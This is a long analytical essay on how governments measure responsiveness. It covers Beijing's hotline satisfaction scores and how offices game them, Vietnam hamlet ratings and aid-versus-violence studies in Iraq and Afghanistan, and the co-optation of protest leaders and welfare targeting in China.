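*From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) compares complaint handling before and after the reform. In 2017 a resident phoned repeatedly about a blocked storm drain. For more than two weeks a city bureau and the local township each said the other was responsible, and they acted only after she posted her story on social media. Under the new system, software sent a report of an illegal building to a street office and two district bureaus at once, and a missed deadline would have lowered the scores of all three. Average handling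 time fell from over 20 days to under five. Some offices also began to act before anyone called. One district started inspecting air-conditioner drains in June, ahead of the usual summer complaints.

The rankings seem to change what offices do. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *"Honor List" and "Shame Roll"*, estimated the effect of landing in the bottom ten by comparing offices just inside it with those just outside, which should otherwise be much alike. Offices on the list improved by 4.4 points more the next month, and by about 27 more places in the ranking. Offices that just made the top ten improved by 36 fewer places than those that just missed it.

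A gain of 4.4 points is equivalent to 13 more callers in every hundred saying "yes" to one of the three questions. The gain could have come from repair crews working harder or from staff being friendlier on the phone. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't directly reflect a socially desirable outcome.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern across the whole ranking in 2019 and 2020. Offices at the bottom raised their scores by up to 10 per cent the next month, while scores at the top fell by about 5 per cent. Chance alone would produce some of this, but a smaller effect remained after the researchers allowed for it. Their interviews with officials suggest that an office puts more staff on complaints after a bad month and turns to other work, such as attracting investment, after a good one. The attention residents get therefore depends partly on their office's rank the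 month before.

Wenzhao Li of Renmin University co-wrote all three of these studies, so they are not independent checks on one another. He also praised the reform at the city's own forum in 2024. His team had access to meetings and internal figures, which gave the research unusual detail.

### How much a rise to 97 per cent can show

Easier requests can't explain most of the rise in the resolution rate from 53 to 97 per cent, assuming that offices resolve all easy requests and 30 per cent of hard ones, and that neither rate has changed since 2019. On those assumptions, hard requests would have to fall from 67 per cent of the total to 4 per cent. If the number of hard requests stayed the same, the total would have to grow almost sixteenfold. It grew to between three and four times its 2019 level, judging by the call numbers that Wei and colleagues give for 2020. Either offices solved more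 problems, or callers became more willing to say that they had.

The average also overstates the chance that a complaint needing several agencies will be resolved. Li, Zeng and Liu report that joint handling resolved 78 per cent of these complaints in 2022, up from 42 per cent in 2017. The overall rate was already 97 per cent by the end of 2022. If both figures define "resolved" in the same way, complaints needing several agencies can make up at most 14 per cent of the total, even if offices resolved all the others.

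I find the timing of that 97 per cent odd, too.

In the autumn of 2022, complaints about lockdowns and access to medical care flooded the hotline. Li, Zeng and Liu say these were more than local offices could resolve. The city may have scored these complaints separately, or callers may have given offices credit for trying.

The number of contacts does not track the number of problems either. It includes simple questions, as well as complaints from all over China about ticketing companies registered in Beijing. Contacts about heating, water and power fell in 2024, which may be because those services improved, but may also be because some people gave up calling. The call-backs would not reach those people.

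### Replies without repairs

Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025), in *Mechanical Responsiveness*, studied officials' written replies to online petitions in a district of 1.12 million people. The district is in a large city they call T City, which judges its officials on prompt handling, repeat petitions and public satisfaction, among other things. They sorted 861 published petitions from 2022 to 2024 by the government's response. They also drew on 64 interviews with 28 petition officials, 22 petitioners, eight court or judicial staff and six experts.

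In the best kind of response, officials dealt with the problem, as when they cleared rubbish from a riverbank within seven days. In the second kind, they investigated the problem but did not necessarily solve it. After work at a nearby factory site cracked the walls of a Mr Ruan's home, officials carried out an inspection and advised him to go to court. In the third kind, they only replied. When residents asked for the removal of chemical plants whose fumes were harming their health, the government answered that a rural housing project was on hold and thanked them for their support.

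The district completed 91 per cent of petitions a year but resolved only 32.4 per cent of environmental complaints, the most common type. The 91 per cent figure covers petitions of every type. The article also gives 32.4 per cent as the share of petitions that arrived online in 2019, which may be a coincidence or an error.

Even so, an official in the petition office described this gap between completing petitions and resolving them. Staff must reply even when a demand has no basis in law or policy, or the district has no money for it, and in those cases, the official said, "we can only do it perfunctorily". The district probably looks better in the published petitions than it was, because officials held back sensitive cases and those that might lead to collective action. Disputes over relocation and unfinished housing rarely appeared.

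The district also runs a petition service modelled on food delivery. Residents scan a code to place an "order", and officials who don't reply within seven days face discipline. Completion rates reached 100 per cent, yet more people bypassed local officials and petitioned higher levels of government. Hu and colleagues don't say how many more, and an easier way to complain may have encouraged people to pursue cases they would once have dropped. Still, people whose problems had been solved would have had little reason to do so. National media praised the scheme, and the petition office's top leaders moved on to the body that disciplines party members.

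Solving a problem didn't always protect the official who worked on it. In 2023 a building-site owner owed wages to more than 130 migrant workers, and officials arranged an online mediation in which he agreed to pay within ten days. One worker, who wanted his money in five, insulted Ms Fang, a new receptionist at the petition office, and reported her to the disciplinary commission. Her superiors spoke to her about it and used the case to warn other staff. She concluded that officials should be "cold and neutral" towards petitioners. A satisfaction score would have counted this worker's case as a failure, even though the owner had promised to pay him in full.

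### Answering for someone else's powers

That mediation involved judges and the police, who had powers the petition office lacked. Grassroots offices often lack such help, according to *Engagement without Resolution* (He, 2025). The study draws on interviews with more than 60 officials in one district of a large eastern city. Subdistrict and community offices there were primarily responsible for more than half of all types of complaint, and for over 85 per cent of those classed as petitions and stability maintenance, but district departments kept most enforcement powers.

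One community official spent most of a day trying to mediate a labour dispute while the employer ignored him. The employer agreed to pay as soon as someone from the labour department told him to.

Under a scheme that began in Beijing, a grassroots office can "blow the whistle" to summon a department with the necessary powers. Officials told He that departments often sent junior staff who couldn't decide anything. One department sent somebody to take a photograph as proof that it had taken part, which was enough because the district assessed departments mainly on whether they turned up and how promptly. When asked for help, another department sent a letter ordering the community office to fix the problem by a deadline.

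An office in this position can do little to raise its resolution rate, but it can still try to raise its satisfaction rate. Officials said they tried to placate complainants by showing more care and kindness. That took time they didn't have, and it didn't always work. One property dispute reached the provincial government after a department sent a temporary employee to deal with it.

These officials had an interest in exaggerating their burdens, as He points out, and interviews can't measure how far problem-solving declined. Beijing may also have fixed part of the problem by making departments share the score, but the evidence is mixed. He cites a 2019 official report and a survey of subdistrict officials that both found departments still shirking. But in 2021 Li, Zeng and Liu watched a street director put the live scores on a screen in front of district leaders and blame a bureau chief for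 a late inspection report. A city that copied the call-backs without grading the departments that have the power to fix problems would mostly be grading the officials who take the complaints.

### Performing for callers and for superiors

The political scientist Iza Ding uses "performative governance" for the theatrical use of language, symbols and gestures to give citizens an impression of good governance. Hu and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully describe what they saw. Their own term, "mechanical responsiveness", refers to officials who produce whatever their superiors check, such as a reply within seven days, mainly to look obedient and avoid punishment. The two can overlap, but they should leave different traces:

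| | Reply on time | Caller satisfied | Cause dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redress | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Mechanical responsiveness | Yes | Often not | No |
| Performative governance | Not necessarily | Often | No |

Under a completion target, a mechanical reply counts as much as redress. Asking the caller should expose many mechanical replies, including the one about the housing project. But once superiors judge officials by callers' answers, officials have to please callers to please their superiors, and a sympathetic phone call is usually cheaper than a repair. Beijing's score therefore protects better against mechanical responsiveness than against performative governance.

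Officials might also press callers for a good rating. They can reach them, since the town received Mr Wang's surname and phone number along with his complaint. The city can withhold a caller's details when the complaint accuses local officials, but Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues note that officials can still find out who called. Mr Wang had no obvious reason to pretend he was satisfied, because his rubbish had gone, but a tenant who needs the same office's help next month might be less frank.

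*Subjective Performance Evaluation Influence Activities and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, a large randomized experiment by de Janvry, He and colleagues, found that Chinese civil servants put effort into winning over the particular person who evaluates them. Those evaluators were supervisors, so the experiment only indirectly supports the worry about callers, and it doesn't show how often anyone presses callers.

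Some scoring rules add to the temptation to placate callers instead of fixing their problems. In July 2026 Gu Ping'an, a professor at the Central Party School, and a doctoral student there wrote in People's Daily that hotline assessments in China give heavy weight to how many bad call-back ratings an office has "rectified". An office can do that by fixing the problem or by calling the complainant repeatedly until she changes her rating.

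### Closed tickets and recurring problems

Gu and his co-author mainly criticize some places for assessing whether an office handled a single ticket well, but not whether similar problems became less common. Suppose a pipe in the hypothetical city bursts every month. A crew patches it within a day each time, and all twelve callers say the office resolved the problem and they are satisfied. The office scores 100. If it replaced the pipe, it would lose those twelve good ratings and might gain a few bad ones from people annoyed by the roadworks. Li, Zeng and Liu also warn of quick fixes that close a file within the seven-day limit without fixing the cause.

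A system built around individual complaints can do a lot for the people who make them. In *How institutionalized feedback works*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) analysed 238,835 messages to a national online board and 793,119 to a site in Wuhan, and found that complaints drew better responses than other messages. They caution that relying too heavily on managing complaints could hinder substantial reform.

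Beijing has also tried to deal with the causes of complaints. Since 2021 it has used hotline data to choose common problems, such as broken street lamps, for special attention. In 2024 it chose 13 types of complaint, completed 372 tasks and introduced 104 policies. These figures count work done and don't show how many of the problems came back.

Anyang, a city in Henan, reports a result closer to what Gu and his co-author want. It holds a monthly meeting on a theme picked from two or three types of frequent or rising complaint. During the meeting, the city's party secretary chooses complaint tickets at random, phones the residents and settles on a remedy, and the disciplinary authorities follow up. After 12 meetings, daily complaints about the same kinds of problem had fallen by more than 30 per cent.

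The random calls make that figure more believable, since local officials can't choose which residents the secretary speaks to. But the figure still measures a fall in complaints. If other cities made such a fall their target, offices would again benefit from anything that kept people from calling, which is the incentive that grading by complainants was supposed to remove.

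## Aid, opinion and violence figures in counterinsurgency

A government fighting an insurgency can rarely phone residents to ask whether it has solved their problems, so it counts attacks instead. It may pay for wells, schools and roads partly to lower that count. A well that gives a village clean water still redresses a grievance, even if the officer who paid for it only wanted fewer ambushes. But attacks can also fall in a village that has received nothing.

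### How services are supposed to reduce violence

"Hearts and minds" is the usual name for the idea that governments defeat insurgents by winning over the people they live among. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, turn the idea into a model with three parties. The government decides how much to spend on services and how hard to hunt insurgents, while the insurgents decide how many attacks to attempt. Civilians then decide whether to tell the government what they know, such as who planted a bomb. In the simplest version, they tell it if

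g + v > n

Here g is the value of the services civilians would get under government control, v is the violence they would escape, and n is how strongly they would otherwise prefer the insurgents to be in charge. The government and the insurgents don't know n exactly. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and v is 3. If g is 2, the chance that civilians inform is 50 per cent. If the government raises g to 4, the chance rises to 70 per cent. Attacks are then more likely to fail, so the insurgents attempt fewer.

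The prediction fails if villagers will get the services no matter who is in control, because they then gain nothing by informing. The government must also be strong enough to act on a tip, as American forces in Iraq were. However, the services don't have to address what made people angry. If villagers rebelled because officials had stolen their land, the government might get enough information to end the rebellion by providing a good clinic, without returning any of the land.

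### Rating hamlets in Vietnam

In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam began rating the security of hamlets (small rural settlements). Feichtinger (*Computing Counterinsurgency*, 2022) describes their Hamlet Evaluation System as a population database combined with monthly surveys, and says it was highly controversial even then.

At first, American district advisers used their own judgment to grade each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions on the ground, according to *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017). The United States then hired a consulting firm to design a more objective grading system. From July 1969, advisers and their subordinates worked with South Vietnamese officials to answer 169 questions about security, politics and the economy. Military planners began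 using the new scores in 1970. Nobody collected answers for the roughly 3 per cent of hamlets controlled by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents.

A computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it began by treating the five grades as equally likely, then adjusted their probabilities after each answer. Suppose that the only question is whether guerrillas entered the hamlet last month, and that the probability of a "no" is 0.9 in an A hamlet, 0.8 in a B, 0.5 in a C, 0.3 in a D and 0.1 in an E. (These probabilities are invented.) With 5 points for an A and 1 for an E, a hamlet that answers "no" has an expected score of

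(5 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1) / 2.6 = 3.81

where 2.6 is the sum of the five probabilities. The computer rounded this to 4, a B, and then combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time.

The actual probabilities came from a survey of field officers, whose answers varied widely. The designers dropped the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. The revised system therefore applied the same rule to every hamlet, but the rule was still based on officers' opinions.

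Rounding also made some hamlets look more different than they were. The computer combined two scores by averaging them and rounding down. A hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49 therefore got a B, while one with 4.7 and 4.5 got an A.

Historians and veterans disagree about how badly the ratings misled people. David Donovan, who watched advisers collect the data, wrote in a 1985 memoir that they were overworked, answered hastily and inflated their answers over time to suggest progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that his experience was typical, because scores tended to get worse during the years they studied. That is a fair reply about the revised system, but advisers may still have inflated their answers if conditions worsened faster than the scores. The historian Gregory Daddis puts more blame on the people who read the summary figures without working out what the figures implied about policy.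 But Hunt writes in *New Directions* that the Nixon White House thought the findings vague and knew that people disbelieved claims based on them.

The army's count of enemy dead was a worse measure. It was exaggerated and included civilians, so a soldier could add to it by shooting a farmer. Some parts of the military treated the count as an important sign of success. In 1970 the army's lawyers reported "a certain inescapable logic" to the accusation that this emphasis led troops to break the rules protecting civilians.

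*Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable, 2012), a study for the RAND Corporation, examines how the United States assessed its campaigns in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Connable argues that counterinsurgency is too unpredictable for centralized, quantitative assessment, and proposes "contextual assessment" instead. An adviser in Vietnam could have written that a hamlet was quiet because the local guerrillas were away for the harvest, but a planner in Saigon could not have learned that from a B in the hamlet ratings. Written accounts can also mislead, since an adviser who inflates answers to a questionnaire can write an optimistic report too.

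### What the hamlet data later revealed

Researchers learned much more from the same data by comparing similar hamlets than by reading the summary scores. Planners considered a hamlet's security score, among other things, when choosing where to bomb. Dell and Querubin recalculated the unrounded scores and found that hamlets just below a rounding threshold were more likely to be bombed than hamlets just above it. The two groups had been alike beforehand, so the bombing probably caused the differences that appeared later.

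The bombing strengthened the insurgency. Compared with no bombing, an average amount raised the probability that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points; 38 per cent of the sample had one. It lowered the probability that the local government systematically collected taxes by 25 points and access to primary school by 16 points. The extra insurgent activity then lowered the hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely. A planner who trusted the score would have concluded that the hamlet needed more bombing, without seeing that earlier bombing had helped to make it dangerous.

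These estimates apply to places that planners bombed because of a marginal score, not to places where the air force had good intelligence about a particular target.

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army commanded one region and relied on heavy firepower. The Marines commanded the other, where they placed small units in villages and supported schools and clinics. Before the Marines arrived, the two sides had similar numbers of Viet Cong attacks. Afterwards, hamlets on the Marines' side had better education and health care, fewer attacks and fewer armed insurgents.

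In opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in the Marines' region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans and 14 points more likely to express full confidence in the South Vietnamese government's effectiveness. This suggests that the Vietnamese had not simply decided that the Marines were weak and not worth attacking. But only 13 of the surveyed hamlets were within 25 kilometres of the boundary, so the researchers had to compare places up to 100 kilometres away, which may have differed in other ways. People may also have given the answers they thought the interviewers wanted. And since both regions had foreign troops, the Marines may have lost less goodwill than the army without gaining any.

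### Aid in Iraq and Afghanistan

Berman and colleagues tested their model using data from Iraq's 104 districts for 2004 to 2008. They compared about 169,000 recorded attacks on American, allied and Iraqi government forces with $3.1 billion of spending on nearly 30,000 local projects. Most of the money came from a programme that let military commanders pay for small projects such as water supply.

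Districts that received more aid had more attacks, but this doesn't show that aid made violence worse, because commanders deliberately spent more where they expected violence. The analysis therefore looked at changes within each district and allowed for existing trends. From 2007 on, each extra dollar of aid per resident was associated with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over half a year, or about $63,000 for each attack avoided. There was no clear effect in 2004–2006.

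In early 2007 the United States sent more troops to Iraq and moved many of them out of large bases into neighbourhoods. Berman and colleagues think aid worked better after that because commanders knew more about what residents needed. The results were similar when they left out Baghdad, which had received most of the extra troops. Projects costing $50,000 or less, which officers could approve with less paperwork, reduced violence about five times as much per dollar as larger ones. The other reconstruction programmes, which accounted for about 90 per cent of the money, did not reduce violence.

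The attack records missed much of the violence between Iraqi groups because they covered it only when American forces were present, and busy battalions probably left out some attacks on themselves. The records could also misidentify the attackers. In 2006 gunmen attacked rubbish trucks that a battalion in Baghdad had paid for, and the attacks went into the data before the commander learned that the owner of a rival rubbish company had ordered them.

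The study measured money and attacks but not tips, so it tests whether money and attacks are related without showing that information connects them. It also provides little evidence about redress. Poorer districts got no more of the money than others, and if anything slightly less. A poor, peaceful district with dirty water was therefore a low priority, which made sense for an officer trying to stop attacks but not for anyone trying to meet the greatest need.

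Researchers could run a cleaner test in Afghanistan because villages were chosen at random to get help first. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2025), in *Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies?*, studied the National Solidarity Program, the country's largest development programme, in 500 villages between 2007 and 2011. The half chosen to go first received grants of up to $60,000 for works such as irrigation and roads, and had to elect councils of men and women to help decide how to spend the money, according to the American Economic Association's *Development programs in war zones* (2025). The researchers counted military reports of violence within 15 kilometres of each village and surveyed nearly 14,000 villagers.

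In eight districts in the interior, the programme reduced violence, improved economic conditions and raised support for the government, and these effects lasted four years. In two districts near the Pakistani border, it increased violence. The researchers attribute the difference to how much the insurgents depended on villagers. Insurgents in the interior were mostly local and relied on their neighbours for food, shelter and information. Many near the border came from outside and could retreat to Pakistan, so they could attack projects without worrying about what villagers thought.

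This explanation fits the theory well, and the researchers ruled out differences in ethnicity, opium production and earlier violence. But with only two border districts, it's hard to rule out everything else that was unusual about them.

*Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai, 2020) measured the effects of aid on individuals in Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan. A programme randomly assigned 2,597 at-risk young people to receive three to six months of job training, a $75 payment, both or neither. Training alone improved livelihoods modestly but hardly changed which side participants supported. Cash alone did not raise incomes, and support for the government rose briefly before falling back. A ministry that surveyed the recipients soon after the payment would have reported a success that had disappeared by the next survey.

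### Winning by force and deals with elites

The political scientist Jacqueline Hazelton (2021) argues in *Bullets Not Ballots* that the major counterinsurgency successes since the Second World War came from using force against civilians and co-opting rival elites rather than from good government. Her cases include Malaya, Greece, the Huk rebellion in the Philippines and the Dhofar rebellion in Oman.

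She chose wars that people often cite as proof that winning hearts and minds works. According to Small Wars Journal, the US Army's staff college taught Malaya and Oman as successes when it rebuilt its counterinsurgency course after Vietnam. If reform didn't win those wars, the theory loses some of its best historical evidence.

Governments could also win without reform. Force against civilians can cut insurgents off from food and recruits. A warlord who changes sides brings fighters and local knowledge with him, and the government doesn't have to win over each of his villages. The National Interest's *The Heroes of COIN* adds that governments in Malaya, the Philippines and Vietnam had to establish control before they could worry about legitimacy.

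Some of the newer evidence supports Hazelton. In a study of Chechnya cited by Dell and Querubin, Lyall found that insurgent attacks from shelled villages fell substantially. The gunners were often drunk and fired at random intervals, so chance largely determined which villages they hit. In Iraq, violence in Sunni areas began to fall in late 2006, before the nationwide change in American tactics and after local leaders in Anbar had turned against foreign militants and begun sharing information. Berman and colleagues treat this as a shift in what communities wanted, but Hazelton's emphasis on elites explains it at least as well.

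The main difficulty for Hazelton's argument is that it draws on victories. Victories without reform would show that reform isn't necessary, but testing whether force works also requires looking at defeats. The United States used enormous force in South Vietnam and lost, and the hamlet data suggest that bombing helped its enemy. Hazelton could reply that bombing villages on poor intelligence is different from using force to control a population, and that force must be combined with deals between elites. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test unless someone specifies in advance which kinds of force should work.

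The Afghan village experiment is strong evidence that aid can reduce local violence, and it doesn't depend on choosing historical cases. But Hazelton's thesis is about who wins, and the Taliban took Kabul in 2021. A programme can make eight districts safer for four years even if the government that runs it later falls. Berman and colleagues also suggest that security makes aid more effective and that aid can make people more willing to help the security forces. If so, there may be no clear answer to whether force or aid won a war.

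If Hazelton is even partly right, the end of a rebellion is weak evidence that the government has redressed the rebels' grievances. Peasants who rebelled over land might stop fighting because they now have land, because soldiers have moved them into guarded settlements, or because their commander has accepted a post in the capital.

### What a quiet village can mean

*The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used the hamlet data and found that killings of civilians depended on how much territory each side controlled. The insurgents killed selected people mainly where they had most but not all of the control. Where they had full control, they had few opponents left to kill and less need to frighten anyone. A fall in violence during the war could therefore mean that either the government or the insurgents had won a village.

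Attack counts also depend on how many targets insurgents can reach. The army's search missions in Vietnam often found the Viet Cong by sending troops where they would be attacked, a practice critics called "dangling the bait". Dell and Querubin warn that this practice could explain part of the difference between the army's region and the Marines' in attacks on troops. Suppose a battalion makes 100 patrols one year and is attacked 20 times, then makes 40 patrols the next year and is attacked 12 times. Attacks have fallen by 40 per cent, but the risk on each patrol has risen from 20 to 30 per cent.

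Counting attacks per patrol corrects for that, but it can't show why a village is quiet. The government also needs to know, at a minimum, what happens when its unarmed officials visit and what residents say anonymously.

| Why the village is quiet | When officials visit or stay overnight | What residents say anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| They accept the government | Officials are safe without a large escort | They volunteer information and say they would keep the government |
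| They are afraid of the government | Officials are safe, but people avoid them | They describe threats or abuse by its forces |
| Insurgents control it | Officials stay away, or need troops to get in | They describe insurgents collecting taxes or settling disputes |

Officials' visits are most useful for detecting insurgent control. The revised hamlet questionnaire included questions on whether the village chief visited every neighbourhood at least once a month and whether the local government systematically collected taxes. Those answers are better evidence of who governs a village than a month without gunfire. Visits are less useful for distinguishing acceptance from fear, because officials may also be safe in a frightened village.

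Anonymous surveys can help show whether residents are quiet out of fear, provided the interviewers don't arrive with a patrol. The government could also withdraw some of its troops from a few villages and see what people do. If residents start protesting against local officials, fear was probably keeping them quiet. If insurgents return and nobody reports them, residents may support the insurgents or be afraid of them, and the government would still have to ask residents which it is.

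These observations can conflict, as they did along the boundary between the Marines and the army. The Marines' side had fewer attacks, and people in the Marines' region gave friendlier answers. But the Viet Cong's political network was about as likely to be active on the Marines' side as on the army's, and it was active in most of the hamlets the researchers compared.

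## Co-opting the people who lead the complaint

A rebel commander who accepts a post in the capital may send his fighters home, whether or not the peasants among them get their land back. Governments can win over the leaders of a union or a residents' group in the same way. This kind of co-optation quiets critics without meeting their demands. It can take little effort, because many campaigns depend on a few people who write the leaflets, book the hall and know whom to phone.

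### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The sociologist Philip Selznick developed the concept of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The US government had created the authority in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor farming region, where it needed local support. Selznick defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. Under this definition, people can be co-opted whether or not they get what they want.

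Some co-opted groups gain real power. The Tennessee Valley Authority handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to better-off farmers. It gained local protection, but the colleges' allies pushed it to keep less public land around its reservoirs and to side against federal agencies that helped poorer farmers. Selznick called this informal co-optation, because the authority shared power without announcing it. In formal co-optation, an organisation publicly gives people a role, such as a place on a local committee, but keeps the power for itself.

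*Power Plays*, a later history of the authority, puts more weight on political conflicts over the New Deal and on "ruthless domination", so co-optation may explain only part of how the authority developed.

### Gamson's four outcomes

William Gamson, also a sociologist, distinguished two things that a protest group can win in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). A group wins acceptance if its opponents come to treat it as a legitimate representative, for example by negotiating with it. It wins new advantages if the people it speaks for get benefits it was seeking. Applied to a campaign for clean water in the hypothetical city, this gives four outcomes:

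| | Residents gain new advantages | Residents gain nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign wins acceptance | **Full response:** the city negotiates with the campaign and replaces the pipes | **Co-optation:** the campaign's leaders join a water panel and the old pipes stay |
| The campaign does not win acceptance | **Pre-emption:** the city refuses to meet the campaign but replaces the pipes | **Collapse:** the campaign breaks up and the old pipes stay |

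Residents get clean water under full response and pre-emption, but not under co-optation. However, the organisers may feel ignored after pre-emption and may feel that they have won after co-optation. A ministry that judged the city by the organisers' satisfaction could therefore be wrong in both cases.

Gamson studied 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. Most either won both acceptance and new advantages or won neither, which suggests that the two usually came together. This is somewhat reassuring about protest in the United States, but it is little evidence about countries where the government decides which groups may exist.

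### A seat without a decision

Consultative bodies are a common way to offer acceptance alone. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein's 1969 article on American planning programmes, ranks forms of participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens have. On the fifth rung, which she called "placation", poor residents may advise, but officials keep the right to decide. One method is to put a few handpicked "worthies" on a committee, which Coventry City Council's *Arnstein Ladder of Participation* describes as co-option.

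On the sixth rung, partnership, citizens can negotiate with officials. On the top two rungs, they hold most of the seats or manage the programme themselves. Suppose residents hold three of the nine seats on the city's water board. If the other six members vote together, the residents will lose every vote, however well they argue. If the board needed the consent of two residents to pass its budget, the residents could bargain for pipes.

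Advice can still change minds, and a resident on the board may see engineering reports that the campaign could never get. Arnstein herself called her ladder a simplification. The ladder ranks how much control people have, but a board with no residents on it might still replace the pipes.

### How autocrats share power

Autocrats often co-opt people through legislatures and parties. Jennifer Gandhi argues in *Political Institutions under Dictatorship* (2008) that some rulers need cooperation from groups outside the regime. A legislature gives those groups somewhere to state their demands and bargain without appearing to resist in public. On her account, they can win real policy concessions.

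In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik distinguishes the ruler's problem of controlling the population from that of sharing power with allies. Allies fear that the ruler will break promises once he is strong enough, and regular meetings of a council or party committee help them notice if he does. Ruling parties also make junior members do the dull work first and reward them later, so a member who has spent ten years earning a promotion loses the benefit of that work if the regime falls.

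Most autocrats are in more danger from their allies than from popular uprisings. *Buying Inertia* (Pan 2015) cites Svolik's figures on autocrats who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 68 per cent of them, and popular uprisings removed 11 per cent. A ruler who hands out posts to stay in power therefore has reason to give them to people who threaten his rule, who may not be the people with the worst grievances.

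### Welfare for people who might cause trouble

Pan's dissertation examines whether Chinese officials distribute welfare in a similar way. Dibao, China's minimum livelihood guarantee, pays cash to households below a local income line. In one neighbourhood of Qingdao, a street vendor whose husband had recently hurt himself asked about it, and the residents' committee told her not to apply. A healthy man in his forties who lived ten minutes' walk away was receiving it. He had recently left prison and had threatened to protest over an injury he suffered there. Neighbourhood informants, known as block captains, reported this to the committee, which arranged Dibao for him to "stabilize his mental state". The money helped his family but was not compensation for his injury.

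To test whether threats mattered more widely, Pan submitted requests for help with Dibao to county governments' websites. Half described a family's hardship, and the other half also threatened collective action. The threat raised the share of counties that replied from 23 to 31 per cent, and the share that gave specific, useful information from 13 to 19 per cent. Pan varied the wording at random between counties, so the threat very probably caused the difference. However, a helpful reply doesn't mean that a family would receive payments. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2014) found that threatening to report a county to higher authorities also made it more responsive.

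A survey of 97 neighbourhoods in four cities came closer to measuring who was paid. Interviewers asked residents whether they knew their block captain, to gauge how much the captain was likely to know about them. They also asked each residents' committee whether any Dibao recipients were former prisoners, Pan's proxy for people likely to cause trouble. The estimated probability that a committee reported such recipients was 43 per cent where captains were well known and 14 per cent elsewhere.

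These estimates are imprecise, because only 12 of the 78 neighbourhoods with usable answers had any such recipients. Former prisoners are also a rough stand-in, because most committees that named a crime named drug use, and helping people after prison is an ordinary aim of welfare. Well-informed committees were less likely than the others to report disabled recipients, which counts against the possibility that they were just better at finding poor people. Pan also found that officials gave out extra benefits before politically sensitive periods, when there would have been no particular reason for poverty to rise.

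Pan later published a book on Dibao, *Welfare for Autocrats*. In a review, Vortherms (2022) notes that the book also draws on a nationally representative urban survey. People whom the state had listed as potential troublemakers were more likely to get help than others who were equally poor. Vortherms's main criticism is that Pan doesn't explain when we should expect the pursuit of public order to "seep" into other policies, such as education.

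An auditor who checks files one at a time could miss this favouritism. In one of Pan's examples, 40 of 100 households are poor enough to qualify. Five of them are destitute and six others might protest. If officials pay those 11, every recipient is eligible, and the auditor would see the pattern only by comparing them with the 29 poor households left out. Officials have had plenty of room to choose among eligible households. A 2012 study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences found that only 20 to 30 per cent of them received Dibao, the South China Morning Post reported. Stricter supervision may not help those left out, since *Central–Local Relations, Accountability and Defensive Administration* found that discipline inspections led cities to cut the number of people covered.

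*Repressing with Social Assistance*, a chapter of Pan's book, reports that the payments may not reduce protest on average among the people targeted, though they deter specific acts by recipients whom officials watch closely. The payments can also anger other residents. In the neighbourhood survey, the estimated probability that a committee named residents' complaints as a major difficulty in running Dibao was 55 per cent where former prisoners received it and 20 per cent where they did not.

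### When a favour is a first concession

People who accept a post or a payment may have good reasons. A campaigner who joins the water board gives up some independence, but may learn how the budget works and win money for pipes two years later. The agricultural colleges changed the Tennessee Valley Authority's policy from within, but they had far more power than a residents' group and used it to help people who were already better off.

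Concessions can also grow. Pan cites research by Xi Chen on a county in Jiangxi, where veterans petitioned together in 2006 and the county gave each of them 100 yuan a month in Dibao. When they petitioned again the next year, the county doubled the payment and added an automatic rise of 15 per cent a year. All the veterans gained, which would count as new advantages in Gamson's grid. In 2010 thousands of veterans protested in the provincial capital. Local officials took them home, gave them food and drink, and promised that benefits would follow. An observer in 2010 could not yet have known whether officials would keep that promise.

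Co-optation is also usually less cruel than force. The former prisoner in Qingdao was better off with a monthly payment than back in a cell. But the two can overlap, because visits to welfare recipients also let officials monitor them, and a payment that stops when someone protests is partly a threat.

To judge which is happening, an auditor could compare the campaign's written demands from before its leaders accepted anything with later budgets and completed work. The seats were probably part of a real concession if the board has approved a pipe contract and crews have started digging, but probably not if two years of minutes record only advice. It also matters whether a member can criticise the city in public and keep the seat, and whether people in the same situation get the same benefit without having to threaten anyone.

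### Surveillance and the choice between favours and arrests

Better information about individuals could reduce a ruler's need for concessions. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that because people in a dictatorship hide their opinions, a ruler can't tell committed opponents from people with milder complaints and doesn't know whom to arrest. He can provide schools, clinics and welfare for everyone, which won't win over the committed opponents but may keep the others from joining them. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them becomes cheaper than providing for everyone.

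Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that first linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Counties finished it at different times, so Xu could compare how early and late adopters changed. After the first phase, public security spending rose 4 to 12 per cent more in early adopters than in other counties, depending on the method, while welfare spending grew more slowly. In the camera phase, pilot counties held about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, compared with an average of 0.13.

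The evidence on arrests and security spending is stronger than the evidence on public goods. Pilot counties had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than expected, but Xu found no clear effect on welfare centres or school enrolment. He also counted lower harvests as a sign of less government support for farming, but counties chosen for city cameras may have been losing farmland faster than others. Xu did allow for land area, population and industrial output.

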